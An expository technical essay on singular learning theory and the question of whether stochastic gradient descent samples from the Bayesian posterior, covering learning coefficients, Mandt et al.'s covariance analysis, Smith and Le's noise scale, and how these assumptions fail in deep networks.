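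The learning coefficient $\lambda$ also determines the expected error of the Bayesian average. When the model contains the truth, this error, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution, is $\lambda/N$ to leading order, while the mode's is $C/N$. In regular models both constants are $d/2$, but in singular models $C$ is generally larger than $\lambda$. The product $ab$ does not show this gap, because the data fix only one slope and both constants are one half. In the model $y=a\tanh(bx)$ with a true output of zero, maximisation can also choose the value of $b$ whose curve best fits the noise, which makes $C$ larger than $\lambda$.

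Murfet and colleagues tested this on small networks with synthetic data. They froze the early layers at the MAP estimate and approximated the posterior over the last one or two layers, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo or a Laplace approximation. They fitted the error on new data to a constant divided by $N$. In one architecture, the constant was 5.3 for MAP and 3.1 for sampling over the last two layers. With the Laplace approximation, it was 1,121 for the last layer and infinite for the last two. Sampling beat MAP in all four architectures they tabulated.

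However, they had expected the Laplace approximation to be sound for the last layer alone, where its constant was still at least 200 times that of MAP in every case. Degeneracy between the last two layers cannot explain that part of the failure.

### A dominant region instead of a dominant mode

The same free-energy formula applies to separate regions of one parameter space. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, shows that the region with the lowest local free energy holds most of the posterior. For two regions $U$ and $V$ with best settings $u$ and $v$, the log odds are approximately

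$$\log\frac{p(U\mid D)}{p(V\mid D)}\approx N\big[L_N(v)-L_N(u)\big]+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\log N .$$

Suppose that $V$ fits better than $U$ by 0.01 nats per example but its learning coefficient is higher by 5. At 1,000 examples, the better fit raises the log posterior odds of $V$ by 10 nats and the higher learning coefficient lowers them by 34.5, so $U$ has almost all of the probability. The two effects balance at about 4,170 examples. At 10,000, the log odds favour $V$ by 54 nats.

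The ratio of the widths of two regular modes approaches a constant as $N$ grows. Here the corresponding ratio grows like $N^5$, so more data at first increases the advantage of the worse-fitting region. If the prior density is similar in both regions, MAP estimation selects $V$ even at 1,000 examples, although almost none of the posterior mass lies there.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) reports such a switch in a small network that compresses six features into two dimensions. In one solution, the network arranges five features as a regular pentagon and drops the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687 and $\lambda=7$. In the other, it arranges all six as a hexagon, with a loss of 0.0482 and $\lambda=8.5$. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior at different values of $N$ and found the main transition that the theory predicts.

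A low learning coefficient means that many settings of a model's weights come close to a function, but the function need not be simple in any other sense. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model with output $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is the identity and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is $\frac12$ at the identity and $\frac1{16}$ at the lookup table, so this model favours the more complicated function. Whether real networks favour simple functions is a separate empirical question, and the volume hypothesis is one proposed answer.

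The theory also rests on assumptions that are hard to check for a trained network. The loss must be analytic, which the kinks in ReLU units can violate. If the model does not contain the true distribution, all the best parameter settings must still predict the same distribution, and the log-likelihood ratios must satisfy a condition on their variance. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable these last two assumptions are for real data.

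### Estimating the coefficient in a network

For most networks nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly, but the losses of posterior samples contain information about it. In a regular model, each direction adds $1/(2N)$ to the average excess loss of a posterior draw, so $N$ times that average is $d/2$. In a singular model the same product approaches $\lambda$. At temperature $T$ the excess is $T$ times as large, which leads to the estimator of Lau and colleagues:

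$$\hat\lambda(\theta^*)=\frac NT\Big(\mathbb E_{T}\big[L_N(\theta)\big]-L_N(\theta^*)\Big),\qquad T=\log N .$$

The expectation is over a tempered posterior with an extra Gaussian pull that keeps the samples near the trained weights $\theta^*$. The choice of $T$ comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), which proved that the average total loss at this temperature matches the leading terms of the free energy. For the crossing valleys with a pull of unit strength, exact integration gives an estimate of 0.38 at 10,000 examples and 0.42 at a million. Both are below the true value of 0.5 because the effect of the logarithm fades slowly as the number of examples grows.

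Lau and colleagues draw the samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which takes minibatch gradient steps and adds Gaussian noise. They tested the method on deep linear networks, where exact coefficients are available, and the estimates were accurate for models with up to 100 million parameters. They then trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller minibatches and more momentum were each associated with lower estimates and higher test accuracy. A stronger squared-norm penalty also lowered the estimates. No exact coefficient is available for this network, so the estimates are only informative as comparisons between runs.

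The sampler is not guaranteed to converge in these models. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that the usual convergence theorems assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. A deep linear network with $n$ layers has a loss of degree $2n$, which breaks that limit for any $n$ above 1. The theorems therefore don't cover even the two-parameter example, whose loss has degree 4. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with known coefficients and found that a version of Langevin dynamics that rescales each parameter's steps recovered the coefficients best.

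Other researchers track the estimate $\hat\lambda$ during training. Chen and colleagues found that sudden drops in their network's loss came with jumps in $\hat\lambda$. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for an agent that learns to reach a goal in a grid. It uses regret, the shortfall from the best achievable reward, in place of the loss. These results are consistent with the Bayesian tradeoff between fit and complexity, but they do not establish that the training process samples from a posterior.

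*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) applies the method to individual parts of a network as well as to the whole, and collects 49,588 estimates across training. Each estimate averages all the sampler's updates, including the warm-up steps that analysts normally discard, which make up 150 of the 210 updates for the full model. The estimates therefore depend partly on how quickly the sampler moves away from its starting point, so it is safer to compare them with each other than to treat them as values of $\lambda$.

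The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the evidence for the coefficient as largely retrospective, because researchers match its changes to known events after training and have not yet predicted a transition in advance. A related measurement has passed a different kind of test. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026) sample the same kind of local posterior to measure how a network responds to a change in its data.

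Their network learned to generate grids in which occupied cells connect the bottom to the top. The measurements suggested that it would learn this property more easily from sparser grids. It did learn faster when they retrained it on data weighted towards sparser grids. The local posterior thus contained useful information about training, although this experiment does not validate $\hat\lambda$ itself.

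### What regularisation repairs

Now let the true product be 1. The settings that fit perfectly form the curve $ab=1$, which has one branch where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. The likelihood stays the same if we multiply $a$ by any nonzero number and divide $b$ by it. A Gaussian prior breaks this symmetry by favouring small weights. The points on the curve with the smallest norm are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the two posterior modes lie very close to them.

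With more than one hidden unit, even the modes can form a continuum. *Efficient MCMC Sampling for Bayesian Matrix Factorization by Breaking Posterior Symmetries* (2020) studies the corresponding model with matrices in place of $a$ and $b$. A Gaussian prior can leave the posterior unchanged under every rotation of the hidden units, but a suitable prior reduces these symmetries to sign changes.

Even around a single mode, the posterior also stays spread out. If the prior variance is fixed at 1, 95% of the posterior on the positive branch has $a$ between about 0.44 and 2.3, however large $N$ becomes. More data narrows the posterior across the valley but does not shorten it along the valley. This spread is harmless for prediction, because every point on the curve computes the same function, $y=x$. The mode's predictions therefore nearly match the posterior average, even though the mode describes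 the parameters badly.

The Laplace approximation does more harm, because it extends along a straight line while the valley curves. At the positive mode, its standard deviation along the valley is 0.71. The setting $(1.5,\,0.5)$ is one standard deviation from the mode and has a product of 0.75. With 10,000 examples, the log likelihood there is about 312 nats lower than at the mode.

The same problem occurs in neural networks. *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that predictions made with weights drawn from a Laplace approximation severely underfit, while predictions from a linearised network do not. In the example, the linearised model works because a small step along the valley leaves the product unchanged to first order.

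Ordinary weight decay with a constant coefficient $\alpha$ helps more, because the implied prior narrows as $N$ grows. The posterior therefore contracts along the valley too, and the Gaussian eventually becomes accurate. But with $\alpha=0.0005$ the posterior remains about 45 times as long as it is wide. The penalty for moving one standard deviation along the Laplace approximation is still about 12 nats at 10,000 examples, and it falls to roughly 1 nat only at around 125,000.

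Regularisation can select a single set of weights when the data do not determine one, but the weights remain uncertain. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then determine only the sum of the weights, say 1. A standard Gaussian prior selects $w_1=w_2=\frac12$, but the difference $w_1-w_2$ keeps its prior standard deviation of 1.41 however large $N$ is. For the new input $(1,-1)$, the prediction equals that difference. Using the mode alone gives a prediction of zero and omits this uncertainty, as it would in any linear regression. The posterior here is exactly Gaussian, so the error comes entirely from replacing it with its mode.

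Overparameterised networks can have valleys of this second kind, whose points disagree on new inputs as the two cow classifiers did. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) attributes such disagreements to differences in the networks' internal algorithms. Some disappear with more data from the training distribution, because the settings fit the finite sample equally well but not the distribution itself. Others occur on inputs that the training distribution never produces, and the learning coefficient cannot detect these because it depends only on the loss under that distribution.

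Weight decay favours the point of smallest norm in such a valley, but SGD may stop at another point, depending on its starting weights and noise.

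## The argument that SGD samples from the posterior near a minimum

The case for treating SGD as a Bayesian method assumes that minibatch noise can replace the noise that Langevin dynamics adds to gradient descent. This depends on the size and direction of the minibatch noise.

### Langevin dynamics and temperature

One step of Langevin dynamics is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\varepsilon\nabla J(\theta)+\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon T}{N}}\;\xi ,$$

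where $\varepsilon$ is again the learning rate, $J$ is the penalised mean loss over all the data, $\xi$ is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers and $T$ is the temperature.

To find the stationary distribution, imagine a huge number of copies of the weights, spread over parameter space with density $p$. The gradient carries copies downhill, which produces a flow of $-p\nabla J$. The noise spreads copies from crowded regions into emptier ones, which produces a flow of $-(T/N)\nabla p$. If the two flows cancel everywhere, the density stays as it is:

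$$-p\,\nabla J-\frac TN\nabla p=0\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad p(\theta)\propto\exp\{-NJ(\theta)/T\}.$$

Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, derive this result from the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how a probability density changes over time. At $T=1$ the stationary density is the posterior. Other temperatures give a tempered posterior, and tempering multiplies the covariance of a Gaussian posterior by $T$. As $T$ goes to 0, the distribution shrinks onto the mode.

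*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training without noise need not find the mode, because the order in which temperature goes to zero and time goes to infinity matters. Where gradient descent with no noise ends depends on its starting point, and it may end in a poor local minimum. At a tiny positive temperature $T$, the stationary distribution concentrates on the highest mode, but the process may take an enormous time to reach that distribution. The time to cross a barrier grows roughly exponentially with the barrier's height divided by $T$. For a barrier of 10 nats in the negative log posterior, the exponential factor is about 22,000 at $T=1$ and $10^{43}$ at $T=0.1$.

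The result also requires small steps. In a direction with curvature $a$, the process above settles at a variance of $T/[Na(1-\varepsilon a/2)]$, which is 5% too large when $\varepsilon a=0.1$.

### Langevin dynamics with minibatches

Each Langevin step requires a gradient over all $N$ examples. Welling and Teh (2011), in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, replaced this full gradient with a minibatch gradient and kept the added noise. In their method, SGLD, the added noise at $T=1$ has variance $2\varepsilon/N$ in every direction, and the minibatch noise has covariance $\varepsilon^2C/S$, where $C$ is the covariance of the per-example gradients.

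Cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten cuts the variance of SGLD's added noise by ten and the variance of its minibatch noise by a hundred. With small enough steps, the added noise dominates and SGLD behaves like exact Langevin dynamics. In a direction where the per-example gradients have variance $c$, the two variances are equal at $\varepsilon=2S/(Nc)$, where $S$ is the minibatch size and $N$ is the number of training examples.

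Welling and Teh shrink the learning rate towards zero during training, but slowly enough that the step sizes sum to infinity. SGLD behaves like ordinary SGD at first, because minibatch noise dominates, and later samples from the posterior.

Welling and Teh tested SGLD on a model with two parameters and 100 data points whose posterior has two modes. With minibatches of a single example and 10,000 passes through the data, the samples reproduced the posterior very accurately. In logistic regression on 32,561 records with 123 features, test accuracy levelled off in less than one pass. This is evidence that SGLD is fast, but test accuracy does not measure how well the samples match the posterior.

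The shrinking steps also slow exploration, so practitioners often fix the learning rate. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (2026) notes that SGLD then converges to a biased distribution, because its steps are finite and the minibatch noise persists.

### From added noise to minibatch noise

*A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) observes that Langevin training in discrete steps differs from plain SGD only in its noise. Langevin noise is independent and Gaussian, while minibatch noise has its own structure.

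In online forums, some people go further and claim that SGD is approximate Bayesian updating and becomes exact as the step size approaches zero. Others reply that SGD is just a general optimisation method and has nothing to do with Bayesian inference.

Both sides overlook the learning-rate schedule. If the rate shrinks to zero, plain SGD converges to a minimum, so the reply is correct and the claim about small steps is backwards. But if the rate is constant, SGD's stationary distribution might be as wide as the posterior for some choice of rate. This is possible even though SGD is a general optimiser, because Langevin dynamics also uses only gradients and noise.

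*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also describes SGD as "formally a Gibbs sampler", meaning that it draws weights from a density of the form $\exp(-\text{loss}/T)$. The paper states the assumptions this requires, including small minibatches and a gradient covariance that varies slowly.

### Four premises and a stationary covariance

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2016), in *A Variational Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms*, turned the informal claim into a calculation, which they extended in 2017. It has four premises:

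1. The gradient noise is Gaussian. A minibatch gradient is an average over $S$ random examples, so by the central limit theorem its error is roughly normal, with covariance $C/S$.
2. The covariance $C$ is constant. It generally depends on the weights, but it varies little if SGD stays in a small region around the minimum.
3. The steps are small enough to treat training as a process in continuous time.
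4. The loss is quadratic in the region that SGD visits, with positive curvature in every direction.

Mandt and colleagues also assume that $C$ has full rank, so there is some noise in every direction. They apply the premises only once SGD is near a minimum, and write that little can be said in general about the earlier search phase. Deep networks can violate all four premises.

Put the minimum at zero and let $A$ be the Hessian there. One SGD step multiplies $\theta$ by $I-\varepsilon A$ and adds noise with covariance $\varepsilon^2C/S$. Let $\Sigma$ now stand for the covariance of SGD's stationary distribution. Since a further step leaves it unchanged,

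$$\Sigma=(I-\varepsilon A)\,\Sigma\,(I-\varepsilon A)+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{S}C .$$

Expanding the product, cancelling $\Sigma$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves one term that is still proportional to $\varepsilon A\Sigma A$. The third premise allows us to drop it, which gives

$$\Sigma A+A\Sigma=\frac{\varepsilon}{S}\,C .$$

With a single parameter, curvature $a$ and gradient variance $c$, SGD has variance $\varepsilon c/(2Sa)$, and the posterior has variance $1/(Na)$. They match when the learning rate is $\varepsilon=2S/(Nc)$, which also makes the minibatch noise equal to the noise that Langevin dynamics would add. So in one dimension, plain SGD with this learning rate samples from the posterior. With more parameters, the same learning rate has to make the variances match in every direction.

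### The best learning rate and the exact preconditioner

Mandt and colleagues choose the rate that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from SGD's stationary distribution $q$ to the posterior $f$. For two Gaussians with the same centre this is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,f)=\tfrac12\big[N\operatorname{Tr}(A\Sigma)-\log\det(NA\Sigma)-d\big].$$

Taking the trace of the covariance equation gives $\operatorname{Tr}(A\Sigma)=\frac{\varepsilon}{2S}\operatorname{Tr}(C)$. Since $\Sigma$ is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the determinant term contributes $-d\log\varepsilon$ plus a constant. What remains to minimise, apart from the factor of one half, is $\frac{\varepsilon N}{2S}\operatorname{Tr}(C)-d\log\varepsilon$, and the minimum is at

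$$\varepsilon^*=2\,\frac SN\,\frac{d}{\operatorname{Tr}(C)} .$$

At this rate, $N\operatorname{Tr}(A\Sigma)=d$, so the average excess loss of SGD's weights is $d/(2N)$, the same as for draws from a Gaussian posterior. A match in average training loss is weak evidence that SGD samples from the posterior, because the same total excess can be spread over the directions in very different ways.

To correct the individual directions, we can replace the learning rate with a matrix $H$, called a preconditioner, so that the step becomes $\theta\leftarrow\theta-H\hat g_S(\theta)$. The covariance equation then reads $HA\Sigma+\Sigma AH=HCH/S$. The choice

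$$H^*=\frac{2S}{N}\,C^{-1}$$

makes both sides equal to $2H^*/N$ when $\Sigma=A^{-1}/N$, which is the posterior covariance. Under the four premises, SGD with this preconditioner samples from the exact posterior without any added noise.

The full matrix has $d^2$ entries, which makes it impractical for large networks. A simpler version keeps only the diagonal of $C$ and gives weight $k$ the learning rate $2S/(NC_{kk})$. This is exact only if the gradient noise in different weights is uncorrelated.

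### A steep direction and a flat one

Suppose a model has two parameters, with $C=A=\operatorname{diag}(100,1)$, $N=10{,}000$ and $S=100$. The equality $C=A$ is what a well-specified model gives. The covariance equation then has the solution

$$\Sigma=\frac{\varepsilon}{2S}\,I ,$$

so SGD's weights form a round cloud whatever the shape of the posterior. The steep direction has a hundred times the curvature, which pulls the weights back harder, but it also has a hundred times the noise variance.

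The best learning rate is $2\times0.01\times2/101$, or about 0.0004, which gives plain SGD a variance of about 0.000002 in both directions. The posterior variance is 0.000001 in the steep direction and 0.0001 in the flat one, so SGD's variance is about twice the posterior's in the steep direction and about one fiftieth of it in the flat one.

| Method | Variance, steep direction | Variance, flat direction |
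|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Plain SGD, $\varepsilon=0.0004$ | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| SGD with preconditioner $H^*$ | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| SGLD, $\varepsilon=0.0004$ | 0.000003 | 0.000102 |

The preconditioner here is $\operatorname{diag}(0.0002,\,0.02)$. It halves the step in the steep direction and multiplies the step in the flat direction by about fifty.

The SGLD row follows from the same kind of calculation. The added noise contributes $(2/N)I$ to the right-hand side of the covariance equation, and for $C=A$ the solution is the posterior covariance plus that of plain SGD. The distribution of SGLD at a constant rate is therefore too wide in every direction, which agrees with the general conclusion of Mandt and colleagues. In the flat direction the error is only 2%, because the added noise produces the posterior's spread and minibatch noise contributes little more.

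*Stochastic Gradient Descent Distribution versus Posterior*, a teaching page with simulations, uses a common shortcut that hides the mismatch. It rewrites the round cloud as $\exp(-\text{loss}/T)$. The two agree only if the curvature is the same in every direction, because $\exp(-\text{loss}/T)$ is narrow where the loss is steep. The page concludes that SGD samples from the posterior at $\varepsilon=2S/N$. In the example that learning rate is 0.02, which is too large for even noiseless gradient descent to converge in the steep direction.

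The page's simulation of a regular model shows a close match. It fits the mean and standard deviation of 200 draws from a normal distribution, and the expected curvatures are about 1 for the mean and 2 for the logarithm of the standard deviation. Because these curvatures are similar, a distribution with equal variance in both directions overstates the variance of the logarithm of the standard deviation by only a factor of about two. The page's simulation of a singular model shows a poor match.

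The "best" learning rate also depends on how we measure the mismatch. The divergence above mainly penalises SGD for visiting settings that are improbable under the posterior. The reverse divergence, from $f$ to $q$, mainly penalises it for missing probable ones. Mandt and colleagues show that, if $A$ and $\Sigma$ commute, the reverse version leads to $\varepsilon=\frac{2S}{Nd}\operatorname{Tr}(C^{-1})$. In the example this is about 0.01, or 25 times the earlier rate. According to the covariance equation, SGD would then be fifty times too wide in the steep direction and twice too narrow in the flat one. (The steps are now large enough to strain the third premise, and the actual error in the steep direction would be about twice as big.)

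Momentum does not correct the round shape of the cloud of iterates. Mandt and colleagues find that it only multiplies $\Sigma$ by a constant, which is ten for the common momentum coefficient of 0.9, and that the best learning rate falls by the same factor.

For a prediction that depends on the flat direction, the standard deviation is 0.01 across posterior draws and 0.0014 across SGD's final weights. The final weights are much closer to the mode than a typical posterior draw, which helps plug-in prediction in a regular model. But using the spread of late SGD weights as an error bar would understate the uncertainty sevenfold.

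### Averaging the path of SGD

The weights that SGD visits can be averaged, and the result depends on how long the average runs. Mandt and colleagues show that, when $C=A$, the average over one pass through the data has approximately the posterior covariance $A^{-1}/N$. In a direction with curvature $a$, its variance is the posterior variance times

$$1-\frac{1-e^{-k}}{k},\qquad k=\frac{\varepsilon Na}{S} .$$

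The approximation is good when $k$ is large. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average has 99% of the posterior variance in the steep direction but only 37% in the flat one. Reducing the minibatch size from 100 to 10 raises the 37% to 90%, because a pass then contains ten times as many steps.

Averaging the weights over more passes reduces the variance further. After 100 passes it is about a hundredth of the posterior variance, and the average is close to the mode. One SGD run can therefore produce both an approximate posterior draw, by averaging over one pass, and an approximate MAP estimate, by averaging over many. The last set of weights, without averaging, is generally not a posterior draw or a MAP estimate.

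Mandt and colleagues tested one-pass averages on synthetic linear regression data with 10 inputs and 10,000 examples, generated so that the assumptions held. The averages approximated the posterior covariance faster than SGLD did, but slightly misestimated the smallest variance. The theory also implies that, under the same assumptions, any method that relies only on minibatch gradients needs at least about one pass of computation per independent posterior sample.

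### Weight decay supplies the prior

SGD can only sample from a posterior whose prior is included in the loss. Weight decay includes a Gaussian prior, which makes the target covariance $(A+\alpha I)^{-1}/N$. The noise covariance $C$ does not change, because the penalty adds the same vector, $\alpha\theta$, to every per-example gradient.

Without weight decay, the target is the likelihood alone, which is equivalent to using a flat prior. This target cannot be normalised if some direction has no curvature. Weight decay makes it normalisable but adds no noise to SGD. If no example's gradient has a component in some direction, the posterior there has the prior's standard deviation, $1/\sqrt{N\alpha}$, but SGD shrinks the weights towards zero in that direction and ends with no spread.

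*Stochastic gradient descent based variational inference for infinite-dimensional inverse problems* (2025) samples directly from the prior in directions that the data do not inform. In the other directions it uses constant-rate SGD, with a learning rate chosen to bring the distribution of the iterates close to the posterior.

The prior that a given penalty represents also depends on the noise strength. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) applies Langevin noise directly to the mean loss, so the implied prior variance is the temperature divided by the weight-decay coefficient. A temperature of $1/N$ on that scale corresponds to $T=1$ here and gives the usual variance $1/(N\alpha)$. Doubling the temperature while keeping weight decay fixed doubles the prior variance.

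With squared-error loss, doubling the noise also doubles the model's assumed output-noise variance. A tempered posterior in regression is therefore an ordinary posterior for a model with different prior and noise variances.

### Results on real data

Mandt and colleagues tested the theory on three regression problems. They used linear regression to predict wine ratings (4,898 examples, 11 features) and a property of protein structures (45,730 examples, 8 features), and logistic regression to detect skin in images (245,057 examples, 3 features). They used minibatches of 100 examples for the first two datasets and 10,000 for the third. The covariance of the SGD weights closely matched the covariance equation.

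To compare the methods, they fitted a Gaussian to each method's samples and measured its divergence from a Laplace approximation to the posterior. The table gives the divergences in nats.

| Method | Wine | Protein | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD, best learning rate | 18.7 | 1,000.9 | 0.471 |
| SGD, diagonal preconditioner | 14.0 | 678.4 | 0.921 |
| SGD, full preconditioner | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.005 |
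| SGLD, constant learning rate | 2.9 | 4.5 | 0.905 |
| Variational inference | 44.7 | 478.1 | 5.74 |

The full preconditioner brought SGD close to the posterior on all three datasets, while plain SGD did well only on the skin data. A divergence of 1,000 nats in a problem with eight features means the width of SGD's distribution is badly wrong in at least one direction, even at the supposedly best learning rate. The diagonal preconditioner helped little, so correlations between weights must matter here.

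Mandt and colleagues conclude that the preconditioner matters more than the artificial noise. Their results with the full preconditioner support this, but the SGLD results complicate it, because SGLD had no preconditioner and its added noise still removed most of plain SGD's error on the wine and protein data. The same thing happens in the two-direction example, where added noise fills out the flat directions.

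These experiments provide good evidence for the covariance equation in small models with a single minimum, but no evidence that the four premises hold in a deep network. They are also evidence against the claim that plain SGD samples from the posterior, because the covariance that the equation accurately predicted usually differed from the posterior covariance.

The method can also be used to set the strength of the prior on the weights, which needs less precision. Maximising jointly over the weights and the prior strength has a useless solution, with all weights at zero and an infinitely narrow prior. Mandt and colleagues instead ran constant-rate SGD on the weights while slowly adjusting the prior strength. On two classification datasets, including the MNIST handwritten digits, this gave prior strengths similar to those from variational inference, without a separate search over weight-decay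 coefficients.

### Smith and Le on choosing between minima

The calculation above uses a quadratic loss, which has only one minimum, so it does not show which minimum SGD reaches when there are several. Smith and Le (2017) extend the comparison with Langevin dynamics to this question in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

If Langevin dynamics at $T=1$ runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights in a given basin equals the posterior probability of that basin. Smith and Le call this the evidence in favour of the minimum. In the earlier 100-dimensional example, mode A was 10 nats higher and mode B was 1.2 times as wide in every direction, so the process would spend more than 99.9% of its time near B.

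The temperature sets the balance between height and width. At temperature $T$, the log odds of B over A are

$$-\frac{10}{T}+100\ln1.2 .$$

They are zero at $T=0.55$. Below that temperature the higher peak dominates, and above it the broader one does.

Smith and Le argue that SGD has something like a temperature, controlled by what they call the noise scale:

$$g=\varepsilon\Big(\frac NS-1\Big)\approx\frac{\varepsilon N}{S} .$$

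If the gradient covariance were $c$ times the identity everywhere, SGD with small steps would be Langevin dynamics at temperature $T=gc/2$, where $g$ is the noise scale. For $N=50{,}000$ examples, minibatches of size $S=128$ and a learning rate of $\varepsilon=0.1$, $g$ is about 39, so $T=1$ would require $c$ to be about 0.05. With momentum coefficient $m$, the noise scale becomes $\varepsilon N/[S(1-m)]$.

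The step from Langevin dynamics to SGD is an analogy. Smith and Le acknowledge that minibatch noise differs across directions and changes with the weights. They rely on earlier experiments in which small minibatches led SGD away from sharp minima. The assumption of equal noise in all directions also fits poorly with the well-specified case above, where $C=A$ and equal noise would therefore require equal curvature in all directions.

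The argument predicts a best minibatch size, because SGD stays in deep but narrow minima when there is too little noise and can't fit the data when there is too much. If the best noise scale is fixed, the best minibatch size should be proportional to $\varepsilon N/(1-m)$.

Smith and Le tested this on a network with 800 hidden units, mostly trained on 1,000 MNIST images. Minibatches of 30 gave clearly higher test accuracy than using all 1,000 images in each step, and accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate across two orders of magnitude. It also grew with momentum as predicted, and with the number of training examples once there were more than about 20,000.

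These results support the claim that the noise scale is the quantity that matters. They support posterior sampling less strongly, because any mechanism that depends on $\varepsilon N/S$ would produce the same scaling. The main experiments also used no weight decay, so the implied prior was flat. For a ReLU network, this makes the evidence of a minimum infinite, because the weights can be rescaled along infinitely long paths without changing the network's function. When Smith and Le added a squared-norm penalty, the advantage of small minibatches shrank significantly, which suggests that the effects of noise and weight decay partly overlap in this network.

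A separate experiment tested the link between evidence and generalisation, using logistic regression on 800 images of zeros and ones. The model could memorise random labels perfectly, but its evidence on those labels was always lower than that of random guessing. With the true labels, the evidence was highest at about the same regularisation strength that gave the lowest test cross-entropy. This supports the idea that minima with large evidence predict well. The experiment cannot show whether SGD visits minima in proportion to their evidence, because logistic regression has only one minimum.

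Smith and Le also use the argument to explain why a single posterior sample often has a lower test error than the minimum of the loss. This can happen when the highest mode contains little of the posterior mass, as with mode A. But within a single regular basin, the mode usually predicts better than a sample.

The more recent *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) supports a weaker version of the claim. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which some regions are harder to reach than others. It concludes that SGD's local steady state, if one exists, is effectively a tempered posterior with a correction for how accessible each region is.

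## Where the sampling argument fails in deep networks

The covariance equation of Mandt and colleagues worked well on small regression problems, where its premises roughly hold. In deep networks, the minibatch noise changes with the weights, the step sizes used in practice are not small, and the loss is flat in many directions. Depending on which premise fails, SGD's distribution has the wrong width, collapses to a point, or never becomes stationary.

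### Noise that changes with the weights

In many overparameterised networks, the covariance $C$ of the per-example gradients aligns with the Hessian $A$, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, review the evidence for this and warn that the usual derivation, which relies on an approximation to the Fisher information, can be poor in practice. Where the alignment holds, it produces the round cloud of weights described earlier.

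A more serious problem is that $C$ depends on the weights. With squared error, an example's gradient is its residual, the gap between output and target, times the gradient of the output. A network that fits every example exactly has zero residuals and therefore no minibatch noise. Suppose we fit $y=\theta x$ to targets that contain no errors. SGD stops moving once it reaches the true $\theta$, so its distribution has zero width at any learning rate that lets it converge. A posterior that assumes output noise of variance 1 still has a variance of about $1/N$ if the inputs have mean square 1.

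*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for networks that only multiply weight matrices. SGD's stationary distribution along each learned feature is a single point when the targets contain no noise, and approximately $\exp(-\text{loss}/T)$ when they do. The derivation assumes that the layers are balanced and aligned with the target, but experiments without these assumptions agreed qualitatively.

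Noise that varies from place to place also changes how SGD moves between basins. Huang and Deng describe a calculation by Mori and colleagues for squared-error loss, in which the escape rate depends on the logarithm of the loss and follows a power law in the learning rate, not the exponential law of Langevin dynamics. The time SGD spends in each basin depends on these escape rates, so there is no reason to expect it to match the basin's posterior probability, as Smith and Le's analogy suggests it does.

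### Circulating probability

A distribution can keep its shape while the weights move around inside it in a consistent direction. Physicists call this a probability current. Langevin dynamics has none once it settles, because the flows from the gradient and the noise cancel. Corlouer and colleagues credit Chaudhari and Soatto, among others, with showing that the uneven noise of SGD can produce circular currents, in which the weights oscillate around critical points.

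The quadratic model shows how this happens. With stationary covariance $\Sigma$ and density $p$, the net flow of probability is

$$\mathcal J(\theta)=-\Big(A\Sigma-\frac{\varepsilon}{2S}C\Big)\Sigma^{-1}\theta\,p(\theta).$$

Choose units in which $\varepsilon/(2S)=1$, and take two directions with curvatures 1 and 3, noise variances of 1 and a noise covariance of 0.5 between them. The covariance equation then gives variances of 1 and 1/3 and a covariance of 0.25, so the bracket is

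$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.25\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix makes the weights circulate along ellipses of constant density. The circulation disappears only if $A$ and $C$ commute, which for symmetric matrices means that they share a set of principal directions.

For plain SGD near a quadratic minimum, a current rules out posterior sampling. The covariance equation gives a posterior or tempered covariance only if $C$ is a multiple of the identity, and such a $C$ commutes with every $A$, so it produces no current. This does not extend to all algorithms, since some samplers have currents by design. Huang and Deng also report arguments that these currents help SGD explore wide valleys, which may make it a better optimiser but not a more accurate sampler.

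### Heavy tails

The first premise, that the noise is Gaussian, has caused the longest dispute. Some studies found large gradient errors far more often than Gaussian noise would produce them, and proposed Lévy-stable noise, which has infinite variance and produces occasional long jumps. Under such noise, the time to leave a basin depends mainly on the basin's width instead of its depth. The weights would also have infinite variance around a quadratic minimum, so their distribution could not match a Gaussian posterior at any learning rate.

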